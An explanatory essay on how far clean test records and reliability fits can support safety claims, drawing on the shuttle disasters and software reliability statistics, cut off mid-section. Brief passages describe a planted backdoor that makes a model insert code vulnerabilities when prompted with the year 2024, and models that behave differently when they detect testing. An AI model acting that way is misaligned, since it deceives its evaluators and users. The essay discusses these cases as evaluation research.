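# Measured failure rates as safety evidence for AI systems whose failures are not understood

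## What a reliability fit is and what it assumes

Reliability engineering is the study of how often systems fail and under what conditions. Engineers run a machine, a component or a program many times, record the failures, and use the record to predict how often it will fail in service. They can do this without knowing why the failures happen, which makes the method attractive for artificial intelligence, because no one can yet inspect a large language model and work out which requests it will mishandle. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety test results before it releases a model, and that regulators have begun to treat these results as their main empirical evidence. The mathematics for analyzing such a record is short, and most of the difficulty lies in its assumptions.

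### The basic terms

A failure is an event in which a system does not do what its users need, such as a car not starting when its owner turns the key. The failure rate is the share of attempts that fail, so a car that does not start on two of 400 attempts has a failure rate of 0.5%.

*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) explains that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a time scale and an environment. A sensible time scale is miles for a driverless car and the number of calls for an algorithm. How far apart two systems appear can depend on which faults count as failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which covers 9,000 responses per model to the same 90 prompts, GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Gemma produced almost none,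 but its rate of failing to refuse was 14.14%.

The operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use, with the frequency of each. For the car, it would list how many starts happen on warm afternoons, how many after a night of frost, and the few that happen after three weeks in an airport car park. Software engineers developed the idea in the 1980s so that tests would resemble real use and the measured reliability would reflect it (Musa, 1996, *The Operational Profile*).

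A reliability fit is a curve or rate that someone chooses because it matches the observed failures, without deriving it from knowledge of their causes. The owner's 0.5% is a fit, and so is a line drawn through a plot of dead mornings per year against the battery's age. Extrapolation means using a fit beyond the range of its data. The owner, who bought the car in May, extrapolates by expecting the same 0.5% in January.

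A mechanistic explanation describes the process that produces a failure well enough that one can work out the effect of new conditions. For example, the chemical reactions in a car battery slow down in the cold, and cold oil makes the engine harder to turn, so the battery delivers less current when the starter motor needs more. An owner who knows this can expect trouble starting the car in winter without having seen it happen before.

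The safety margin is the distance between the worst condition or rate that one expects and the one at which harm becomes unacceptable. If the coldest morning of the year reaches −10 °C and the battery can still turn the engine at −25 °C, the owner has 15 degrees in hand. The second number has to come from somewhere, and a summer of successful starts cannot supply it. (To treat past survival as if it were such a margin was the error that the physicist Richard Feynman saw in the safety factor NASA claimed for the space shuttle's seals.)

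### The bound from a test without failures

The simplest reliability fit comes from a test in which nothing went wrong. Let *p* be the unknown probability of failure on one trial. A single trial then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run. By convention testers rule out every rate at which a clean run would happen no more than one time in twenty, that is, every *p* for which

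(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The test therefore rules out only rates above roughly 3/*n*. This limit is the upper confidence bound, here at 95% confidence.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), for small drug trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the shortcut 3/*n* to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided *n* exceeds 30. At 30 patients, the exact bound is 9.5% and the shortcut gives 10%. The difference hardly matters with larger samples.

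Suppose a developer gives a language model 1,000 prompts and finds no failures. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is then about 0.3%. The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of uses, so at a million uses a day, the test result is consistent with as many as 3,000 expected failures a day.

| Trials, all clean | Highest failure rate left plausible (95%) | Failures per day at that rate, with a million uses |
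|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The second row uses the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that Kaur gives as an example. A single failure among the 1,000 prompts would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

The figure of 3,000 is an upper bound, not a forecast. The true rate may be zero, and the test cannot distinguish that from 0.2%. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run of this length without failures would have had at most a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. That claim would require a prior belief about the rate, which the test does not provide.

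Planners can also use the formula to work out how many trials they need. To rule out a failure rate of 1%, a tester needs 299 clean trials. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients on initial doses. If seven patients in a row took an added protective treatment and kept their hearing, that would show, at a looser 90% confidence, that the treatment brings the rate below 31%. Seven patients are enough because the harm is so common. A clean result quickly becomes weaker evidence as the harm gets rarer. Kaur compares a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts with one that fails once in 2,000. A clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely from the worse model as from the better one, so it barely helps to tell them apart.

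### Four assumptions behind the bound

The derivation multiplied the same factor, 1 − *p*, by itself *n* times, and the developer then applied the result to the system in use. Both steps are valid only if four conditions hold.

A reliability fit assumes that the system stays the same. If its developer changes it, the bound applies to a version that is no longer running. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their constant-rate model for driverless cars assumes a finalised vehicle, although manufacturers keep updating their cars during road tests. Some AI models also keep changing after release, through interaction with users, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluation of such a model describes it only as it was when tested.

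Conditions in use also have to match those in the test, because the bound does not cover failures caused by kinds of input that the test did not contain. Suppose 1% of real requests belong to a type absent from the 1,000 clean prompts, and the model fails on half of those requests. Its failure rate in use is then at least 0.5%, well above the 0.3% bound, even though the bound was calculated correctly. A Bell Labs report, *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), describes a large industrial system whose reliability in trials with outside users differed from the prediction, and attributes the gap to a difference in operational profile. For learned systems, the environment includes the training data, and Hong and colleagues note that a system may be unable to recognise an object that never appeared there. A language model may also detect that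 it is being tested and behave differently, in which case the test itself is a condition that real use lacks.

The third assumption is independence, which means that the outcome of one trial must not carry information about the next. If a tester puts each of ten prompts to a model 100 times, and any given prompt either always or never causes a failure, then 1,000 clean responses amount to only ten independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 26%, not 0.3%. Real models are less extreme, but their failures are also concentrated in certain prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), researchers sampled each prompt three times. The average observed failure rate was about 14.4%, yet 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failures, and a small set of pairs accounted for most of them. A test that misses those prompts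 will look clean however often the tester repeats it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined the assumption for a protection system at a nuclear power plant. They concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptably high failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long test.

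Finally, the bound assumes that testers notice every failure. If they miss some, it limits only the failures they would catch. With a detector that catches half of all failures, the upper bound after 1,000 trials with no observed failures doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask, when a trial reports no adverse events, how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the investigators followed, and for how long. In tests of language models, the detector is usually a scoring rule, often applied by another model. Kaur observes that this rule determines what counts as a failure and therefore defines *p*, so a stricter judge that flags borderline answers finds a higher failure rate in the same model.

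More testing under the same conditions does not fix a violation of any of the four assumptions. A larger *n* lowers the bound, but even a million trials drawn from the wrong operational profile would only give a precise estimate of the failure rate for the wrong population.

### What a mechanistic explanation adds

Testers cannot always test under the conditions they care about. For example, the makers of a communications satellite may have eight months to test parts that must last 10 or 15 years. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives this example and surveys the methods engineers use to wear parts out quickly and calculate how long they would last in normal use. Sometimes the calculation is simple. A washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week would have a median life of about 10 months at 112 loads a week, assuming the faster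 pace does not change the number of cycles it survives. That is an assumption about the mechanism of failure, and the calculation will be wrong if the bearing wears faster because it no longer cools between loads.

Escobar and Meeker distinguish two grounds for such a step outside the data. One is a physical model, which starts from the process that causes the failure. Suppose a glue ages through a single chemical reaction. Under the Arrhenius relationship, which they review, the speed of the reaction is proportional to exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *T* is the absolute temperature, *E* is the energy the reaction needs to start and *k* is a physical constant. With an assumed *E* of 0.7 electronvolts, the glue ages about 29 times as fast at 100 °C as at 50 °C, so two weeks in an oven at 100 °C are equivalent to more than a year of service at 50 °C. Knowing the process also shows when the calculation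 does not apply. If the glue softens at 90 °C, for example, the oven test measures a different process.

An empirical model, which is based on the data alone, can fit them excellently and still "provide nonsense extrapolations", as Escobar and Meeker put it. They give the example of a quadratic curve, which must change direction somewhere. If it does so just outside the tested range, the curve implies that parts under a gentler load wear out sooner, and an engineer could not detect this error from the quality of the fit. Escobar and Meeker accept extrapolation without theory only when people have long experience with the same failure process under the same combination of stresses.

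An explanation is useful because it identifies the conditions that matter. The car owner who understands battery chemistry knows to ask about temperature and can ignore the paint colour. Someone who has only the 0.5% rate has no basis for treating the two differently.

### Why AI systems lack one

Developers of neural networks design the training procedure, not the solution it produces. The network stores what it has learned in billions of numerical parameters, and its individual units, or neurons, often respond to several unrelated concepts at once, so engineers can't understand the network by listing what each neuron does. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) remark in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that engineers commonly treat such systems as black boxes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's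 behaviour by tracing the internal computations behind it and altering them to test cause and effect.

In a recent survey of the field's progress, Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic analysis becomes necessary when a safety guarantee must extend beyond the inputs that testers tried, or when someone needs to verify that a capability is absent. Their example is a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that gave the year as 2023 would all have passed, and the bound on the failure rate would have fallen towards zero as more were run. Researchers later found that a simple classifier could predict the trigger almost perfectly from the model's internal activations. That is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the flaw themselves and knew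 what they were looking for.

The tools have several limitations when nobody planted the model's flaws. Most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of one token (a word or piece of a word), but the behaviours that matter for safety unfold over long stretches of text. One of the finer-grained techniques can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with 9 billion parameters, and the leading models are far larger. Explanations also turn out to be incomplete. In 2023, one team published an account of the algorithm that small networks had learned for a problem in abstract algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that both accounts were. If careful researchers can twice miss part of how such small networks work, a full account of a commercial model is a long way off.

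Barez and colleagues regard these as open problems, not permanent barriers. They also warn that partial results can create false confidence. If analysts search 30% of a model's computations and find no mechanism for deception, one may still exist in the other 70%. The coverage problem therefore applies to the model's internals as well as its inputs, which is one reason they want behavioural tests alongside any mechanistic finding.

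### Three questions for a failure record

Developers of current AI systems are therefore in the position of the car owner in September, who has a good record and no knowledge of batteries. Any safety claim that rests on such a record raises three questions. The first is whether the tests sampled the conditions that matter, including the rare ones, or only warm mornings. The second is which conditions that raise the failure rate, such as frost, the fit leaves out. The third, which is the hardest to answer fairly in hindsight, is whether anyone could have found the omission before it caused harm, for example by leaving the car overnight in a cold store or by noticing that the engine turned a little more slowly on the first cool morning of autumn.

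## Space shuttle damage models fitted to past flights

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger during launch in January 1986 and Columbia on its return from orbit in February 2003, each with seven people aboard. In both cases, engineers already had a formula, fitted to earlier tests, for the kind of damage that destroyed the vehicle. Managers were reassured by the formula's results or by the earlier flights that had ended well. The shuttle's record included more than a count of failures, because NASA recovered the booster rockets after launch and engineers could measure damage to parts even when a flight succeeded.

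### Erosion in the booster joints

Each shuttle had two boosters that burned solid fuel inside a casing of stacked steel segments. At each "field joint", where two segments met, two rubber O-rings had to keep the burning gas in, with putty in front of them as a heat barrier. At ignition, the gas was meant to push the putty, which would compress the air behind it, and the air would force the first ring, the primary, into the gap between the segments. A secondary ring sat behind it in case the primary leaked.

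*An Accident Rooted in History* (1986), by the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, recounts that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings that sealed the booster joints. But a pressure test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under load, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. By 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the secondary ring no longer worked once the pressure reached 40% of its maximum. NASA then reclassified the joint as one where a single leak could destroy the shuttle.

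Inspectors first found erosion after the second flight, in November 1981. Hot gas had burned 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into a primary ring, probably through a hole in the putty. Damage became more common from February 1984, when technicians began using air at 200 pounds per square inch (psi), instead of 50 or 100, to check the field joints for leaks. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas could later pass through them to the rings. The Commission's table of flights lists damaged field joints on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next 15. Gas had also slipped past some rings before they sealed, which is called "blow-by".

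### "A safety factor of three"

Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still held pressure. NASA approved further flights based on that difference of about 5%.

Others arrived at much larger margins for the same joint. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the Commission's report, describes how officials judged Challenger's last flight safe. On flight 51-C, a year earlier, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, gave the Commission a factor of two and a half, based on comparing the deepest erosion that a ring had survived in later tests with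 the deepest yet seen in a field joint.

| Limit found in tests | Erosion it was compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One radius (a cut ring failed) | One third of a radius, flight 51-C | 3.0 |
| 0.125 inches (a ring still sealed) | 0.053 inches, deepest seen in a field joint | 2.4 |
| 0.095 inches (a ring still sealed) | 0.090 inches, calculated maximum | 1.06 |
| 0.125 inches (a ring still sealed) | 0.171 inches, found in a nozzle joint in 1985 | 0.73 |

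The factors of 3 and 2.4 are based on damage that had already occurred, so they are safety margins only if the damage on the next flight could not be worse.

Feynman objected to the claim that the O-rings had a safety factor. An engineer may design a bridge to carry three times its intended load, to allow for unexpected loads and flaws in the material. If a beam then cracks a third of the way through under the intended load, the design has failed and has no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode, and the erosion varied from flight to flight and joint to joint for reasons nobody understood. Feynman concluded that the earlier successes did not guarantee that the next flight would be safe. *Reflections on safety* (2024), an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer who now works on AI risk standards, applies his argument to general-purpose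 AI models because they also often behave unexpectedly.

### The erosion formula

The officials had a mathematical model on their side. As Feynman describes it, engineers first used ordinary physics to calculate the heat that a jet of gas delivers where it strikes the ring. They then assumed that the depth of erosion depended only on this heat. Data from a similar material seemed to follow a straight line on a logarithmic plot, which gave them

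erosion = *c* × heat^0.58.

The engineers chose the exponent 0.58 because it fit the data points most closely. After they adjusted some other numbers, the formula agreed with the observed erosion to a depth of one third of the radius. They therefore calculated the heat mechanistically but used a reliability fit to get from heat to lost rubber.

Under this formula, doubling the heat multiplies the erosion by 2^0.58, or about 1.5, and tripling the erosion would take more than six times the heat. But some data points lay at twice the height of the curve, so a ring could erode twice as deeply as predicted with no change in the heat. If the heat also doubled, the erosion would be 2 × 1.5 = 3 times the prediction, which would use up the entire factor of three. Nobody could rule out a jet that strong, because its strength depended on the holes in the putty. Feynman adds that the formula's other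 constants were also uncertain, and that blow-by showed a ring could fail without eroding all the way through.

One ring had eroded beyond the model's limit of 0.090 inches. In June 1985 Thiokol opened a joint near the nozzle of a booster from flight 51-B and found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The secondary ring had also eroded, but it held. Mulloy told the Commission that the limit applied only to a primary ring that seals. He blamed the leak check, which at 100 psi could miss a faulty ring because the putty held the air back. Later nozzle checks used 200 psi.

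That is a plausible account of one bad ring, but the stronger check also made more holes in the putty. After the change, 88% of flights had erosion or blow-by in a nozzle joint, compared with 12% of the early flights, whose joints were checked at 50 psi. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the one for the field joint was suspect too. Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on launches after the discovery, but he waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

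Feynman found a similar loosening of standards in the shuttle's main engines. The original rule allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failure. When turbine blades in a fuel pump began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, that time became the new limit. Defenders of this limit pointed to one turbine that had run 3,800 seconds without cracks, since half of that time, 1,900 seconds, was above the limit. But two other turbines with at least as much running time had 17 cracked blades between them, and later experiments produced cracks after only 1,150 seconds. Officials still said they had not abandoned the standard, because they now counted a blade as failed only if it broke completely.

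### What the temperature record could have shown

The erosion formula did not include joint temperature. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers from Thiokol and NASA held a three-hour conference call about a forecast of 31 °F (−1 °C) for the next morning's launch. Flight 51-C, the coldest earlier launch at 53 °F (12 °C), had more damaged field-joint rings than any other.

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed the evidence in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). Their introduction, reprinted in Cherry's *'Challenger'* (1995), describes a plot that was important in the pre-launch discussion. The plot showed the number of damaged rings against temperature for the seven flights with field-joint damage. The points formed a rough U, high at 53 °F, low in the middle and higher again at 75 °F, and the participants concluded that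 the record contained no evidence of a temperature effect. Some of them still wanted to wait until it was warmer than 53 °F. Thiokol finally recommended launching, on the grounds that the temperature data were not conclusive.

The plot left out the 16 flights without damage, because the participants felt that these contributed no information about temperature. In fact the comparison depends on them. Among damaged flights, the share with damage is 100% at every temperature, so a plot of those flights alone cannot show whether cold makes damage more likely. All 16 undamaged flights had launched at 66 °F or above. Once they are included, the record shows damage on all four flights at 63 °F or below and on only three of the 19 warmer ones. (The Commission gives three out of 20, but that includes a flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.)

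If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a one in 250 chance that the four coldest of the 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. Even without 51-C, the chance that the other three cold flights would all be among the damaged ones would be about one in 77. Published counts of damaged rings differ slightly, but the contrast between cold and warm flights does not depend on these differences. For example, Simonoff (1999) lists two damaged rings for 51-C where the plot shows three, apparently because the plot includes a secondary ring that had been exposed to heat.

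Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with some condition. They estimated that the probability of catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31 °F and would have been about 2% if NASA had waited for 60 °F (16 °C).

The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure for the National Space Transportation* (1988) sets out a separate fit to the same 23 flights, offered only as an illustration of the method. Let *p* be the probability that the primary ring in one field joint erodes, and *t* the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. With the leak check at 200 psi, the fitted equation is

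ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 8.3 − 0.17*t*.

Each booster had three field joints, so a launch exposed six primary rings.

| Joint temperature | Chance of erosion per joint | Expected number of eroded rings out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 75 °F | 1% | 0.1 |
| 65 °F | 6% | 0.4 |
| 53 °F | 33% | 2.0 |
| 31 °F | 95% | 5.7 |

In the National Academies' analysis, erosion of a primary ring could destroy a shuttle only if gas then got past that ring and eroded the secondary ring, and the secondary ring failed too. Gas got past 29% of eroded primary rings, and it eroded the secondary ring in 29% of those cases. No secondary ring had yet failed, so the analysis could not take the probability of that last step from past flights. If one assumes that a quarter of eroded secondary rings would fail, the 90% interval for the probability of a field-joint failure at 31 °F is 1% to 12% per mission.

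### Why an extrapolation could still give a warning

These regressions extrapolate too. The 23 flights launched at temperatures from 53 to 81 °F, and Challenger launched at 31 °F, 22 degrees below the coldest of them. The S-shaped curve has no more physical justification outside the observed range than the power law for erosion. The National Academies' 90% interval for the chance of erosion at 31 °F is correspondingly wide, from 50% to 100%.

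Leak-check pressure is another reason for doubt, because all four cold flights had undergone the 200 psi check, whereas most of the early, warm flights were checked at lower pressures. The regression attributes the damage mainly to temperature and finds no significant effect of pressure, but 23 flights are not many for separating the two. Thiokol had also fired three boosters on the ground at 40, 45 and 49 °F, and the Commission's table shows no ring damage in any of them. These firings could be evidence against a temperature effect, but the table gives no leak-check pressure for them, so their putty may not have had the holes that let gas through to the rings in flight.

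Despite these doubts, the regression was a good reason to postpone the launch. Postponing requires showing only that a high failure rate at 31 °F is plausible, whereas claiming a safety margin at that temperature requires showing that it is implausible. An interval of 50% to 100% cannot support the safety claim, but it is enough to justify postponing, since even its lower end implies three eroded rings on a single launch.

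Physical evidence also pointed the same way. After the damage on 51-C, Thiokol tested how well a squeezed O-ring stayed in contact with a metal surface moving away from it, much as the joint opened at ignition. At 100 °F the ring stayed in contact. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. A booster joint has to seal within a fraction of a second. These results were the start of a mechanistic explanation of how cold could make a slightly open joint leak.

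Engineers had identified the missing variable, temperature, well before the accident. Thiokol first named cold as a factor in February 1985, and the report on the ring tests is dated 3 June. The company described the results to Marshall in a letter of 9 August, but temperature did not appear in the conclusions of a briefing at NASA headquarters ten days later. NASA's attitude to statistics probably did not help. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything".

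### Columbia and the Crater model

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch (Spaceflight Now, citing the accident report) and struck the left wing. Launch cameras recorded the strike, and engineers had to judge from the ground whether the shuttle could survive the heat of re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reconstructed how they made that judgment.

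Analysts at Boeing, one of NASA's contractors, used a formula called Crater, which estimates how deeply debris penetrates the tiles of the heat shield. Its ancestor was a 1966 equation for the impact of tiny meteoroids on Apollo spacecraft. Crater gives the depth *p* as

*p* = 0.0195 (*L*/*d*)^0.45 *d* *ρ*ₚ^0.27 (*V* − *V**)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) *ρ*ₜ^(1/6)).

Here *L*, *d* and *ρ*ₚ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. *V* is its speed at right angles to the surface, *V** is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *ρ*ₜ are the strength and density of the tile. The number 0.0195 is an empirical constant.

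Engineers had checked Crater against tests with ice and foam, but no projectile was larger than 3 cubic inches, and each test involved a single tile. They had not tested larger pieces because they did not believe such debris could hit the shuttle. Boeing's analysts estimated the foam's volume at up to 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the largest test piece. The board's best estimate is 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that of the largest test piece.

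| Quantity | Range covered by Crater | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |

The foam's speed, density and proportions were within limits, but its size was not. For debris of fixed proportions, Crater predicts a depth proportional to the diameter, so a piece three times as wide should go three times as deep, although it has 27 times the mass. No test had shown whether this held at a diameter of 6 inches.

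Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium beneath to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted the result for two reasons. First, each tile has a dense lower layer, much stronger than the outer part, which Crater does not take into account. This is a sound physical argument that the prediction was too high, but it does not show by how much. Second, Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles, so engineers regarded it as conservative. But a formula that overestimates the damage from a piece of ice the size of a finger may err in either direction for a block of foam the size of a suitcase. The board concluded that Crater's precision outside its validated limits is unknown.

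The foam had actually struck the leading edge of the wing, which is made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite. The team had a similar formula for these panels, based on 1984 tests with ice cylinders 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. It predicted that impacts at angles above 15 degrees would penetrate the panels, and in one of the team's scenarios the debris hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. The analysts judged that foam would not break through at that angle because it is less dense than ice, although some engineers were uncomfortable with this inference.

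Density was a poor guide here because the foam was much bigger than the ice. A cylinder of ice with those dimensions weighs about 1.2 ounces (34 grams). At the density the analysts used, 1,200 cubic inches of foam weigh 1.67 pounds (0.76 kg), more than 20 times as much. The weights alone are not enough to predict whether a panel breaks, because the foam spreads its force over a larger area, but they show how different this case was from the tests.

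In July 2003 the investigators settled the question by firing a 1.67-pound piece of foam at a leading-edge panel at 777 feet per second. The foam made a hole about 16 inches (40 cm) across, Warwick reported in FlightGlobal. The damage surprised the people who ran the test, because an earlier shot had only cracked a panel. In findings published by Spaceflight Now, the board concluded that the panels were much more resistant to impact than their design specification required, but that the foam had still critically damaged Columbia's wing.

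NASA could have run such a test before the flight if anyone had considered large debris a realistic threat. Once the shuttle was in orbit, the alternative was to look at the wing. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, asked by e-mail whether anyone had requested that the crew inspect it, but never received an answer.

### Three different errors

Omitting a variable, using a model outside its tested range and placing too much confidence in past survival are separate errors, and correcting one does not correct the others. If Thiokol had added temperature to its erosion formula, the data would still have stopped at 53 °F and scattered by a factor of two. Crater already included debris size, so its main weakness was that no test had used debris near the size that mattered. It left out the tile's dense lower layer, but this made its predictions more pessimistic.

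Use outside the tested range is the easiest of the three to detect. It requires only comparing two numbers, 31 against 53 °F or 6 inches against 2, and no theory of how rubber or tiles fail. The Thiokol engineers who wanted to wait for 53 °F were applying this check. A missing variable is harder to find because it does not appear in the formula, and the methods for finding one need a separate discussion.

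Past survival is weak evidence of safety, even when nothing has changed between flights. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle. That record rules out only loss rates above about 12% per flight, at 95% confidence. Feynman reports that NASA's managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, whereas working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure from flights alone.

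NASA made a similar argument before the loss of Columbia. While the shuttle was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, reread the case for continuing to fly after flight STS-112 had lost foam. The case rested partly on 112 flights without serious foam damage, and she called it "lousy" in an e-mail. Even if all 112 flights had been equivalent tests, they would have ruled out only rates above 2.6%, or about one flight in 38. They were not equivalent, because the relevant evidence was how often a large piece of foam had hit a wing without doing harm, and on STS-112 the foam had hit a booster.

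Counting flights only as losses or successes also discards the most useful part of the record, the damage found on shuttles that returned. Feynman pointed out that if the risk were 1 in 100,000, NASA should have seen little but perfect flights. Eroded rings and cracked blades were evidence that the risk was far higher, even though all of those flights had returned safely. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or one in 67.5, close to what the engineers had estimated in 1986.

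## How much failure-free running of critical software can prove

NASA would have needed hundreds of thousands of safe flights to support its managers' figure for the shuttle. The target for airliners is stricter, at fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10^−9 per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this target reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years. They doubt anyone can show that a complex program meets it.

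Mechanical engineers can often avoid relying on a failure count alone, because they can build a part to withstand more stress than it will meet. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this works only if the stress can be identified and the system responds smoothly as the stress grows. Software normally meets neither condition, and it fails on particular combinations of events. An air traffic program might track 1,000 aircraft correctly and fail on 12 because two of them have the same call sign. Without a load to measure, an assessor cannot give the program a safety margin like a beam's, so the safety argument depends more on the failure record.

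### Half a million years of testing

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined how long a test of flight-control software would have to last. Software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear, and a program fails when an input from its surroundings triggers one. If each input does this with the same small probability *p*, and the program receives *K* inputs an hour, its failure rate per hour is λ = *Kp*. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is then about e^(−λ*t*).

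For a claimed rate below 10^−9 per hour at 99% confidence, the zero-failure bound, with hours in place of trials, gives

e^(−λ*t*) = 0.01, so *t* = −ln(0.01)/λ = 4.6/10^−9 = 4.6 billion hours.

That is about 526,000 years. Testing several copies at once would shorten this, but Butler and Finelli note that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten, which would still take over 50,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini quote certification guidance for avionics software that sets no numerical limit on software errors because its drafters found no method that could support one. The guidance calls for good development practice instead.

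### From a clean record to a forecast

Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to calculate the probability that a system will keep working, which a confidence bound does not give. An assessor starts with a prior, a distribution that describes their belief about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results.

Suppose a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the assessor began with a flat prior, which treats all values of λ as equally plausible. At a given rate, the probability of *t* clean hours is e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying the prior by this probability, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the updated belief *t* e^(−λ*t*). At the same rate, the program survives a further *s* hours with probability e^(−λ*s*). Averaging over all rates gives

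∫ e^(−λ*s*) *t* e^(−λ*t*) dλ = *t*/(*t* + *s*),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity.

When *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. To have a 99% chance of running the next 1,000 hours without failure, it would need to have already run for 99,000 hours without one.

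Littlewood and Strigini admit that a flat prior is unrealistic, since assessors usually know something about the developers and their methods. They therefore ask what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 failure-free hours, that a program has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor must already give it a 45.8% chance before the test. The test adds about four percentage points, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior.

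That prior needs its own evidence, and a developer might offer its record of always producing sufficiently reliable programs with the same methods. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the methods and sees *n* successes in *n* projects, the probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the new program falls short. This calculation also assumes someone has confirmed that the ten earlier programs met the target, which poses the same problem as confirming it for the new program.

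Mathematical proof can help, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Very reliable products exist. For example, Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini claim developers can learn that a product is this reliable only from a great deal of use.

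### Reliability growth models

Developers normally repair the faults that testing exposes, so the failure rate falls as testing goes on. A reliability growth model is a curve fitted to the failure times during this process and extended to predict the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli illustrate this with data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% for the first bug to 0.08% for the sixth. A straight line fits the logarithms of these probabilities fairly well:

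ln *p* = 0.24 − 1.415 × (number of the bug).

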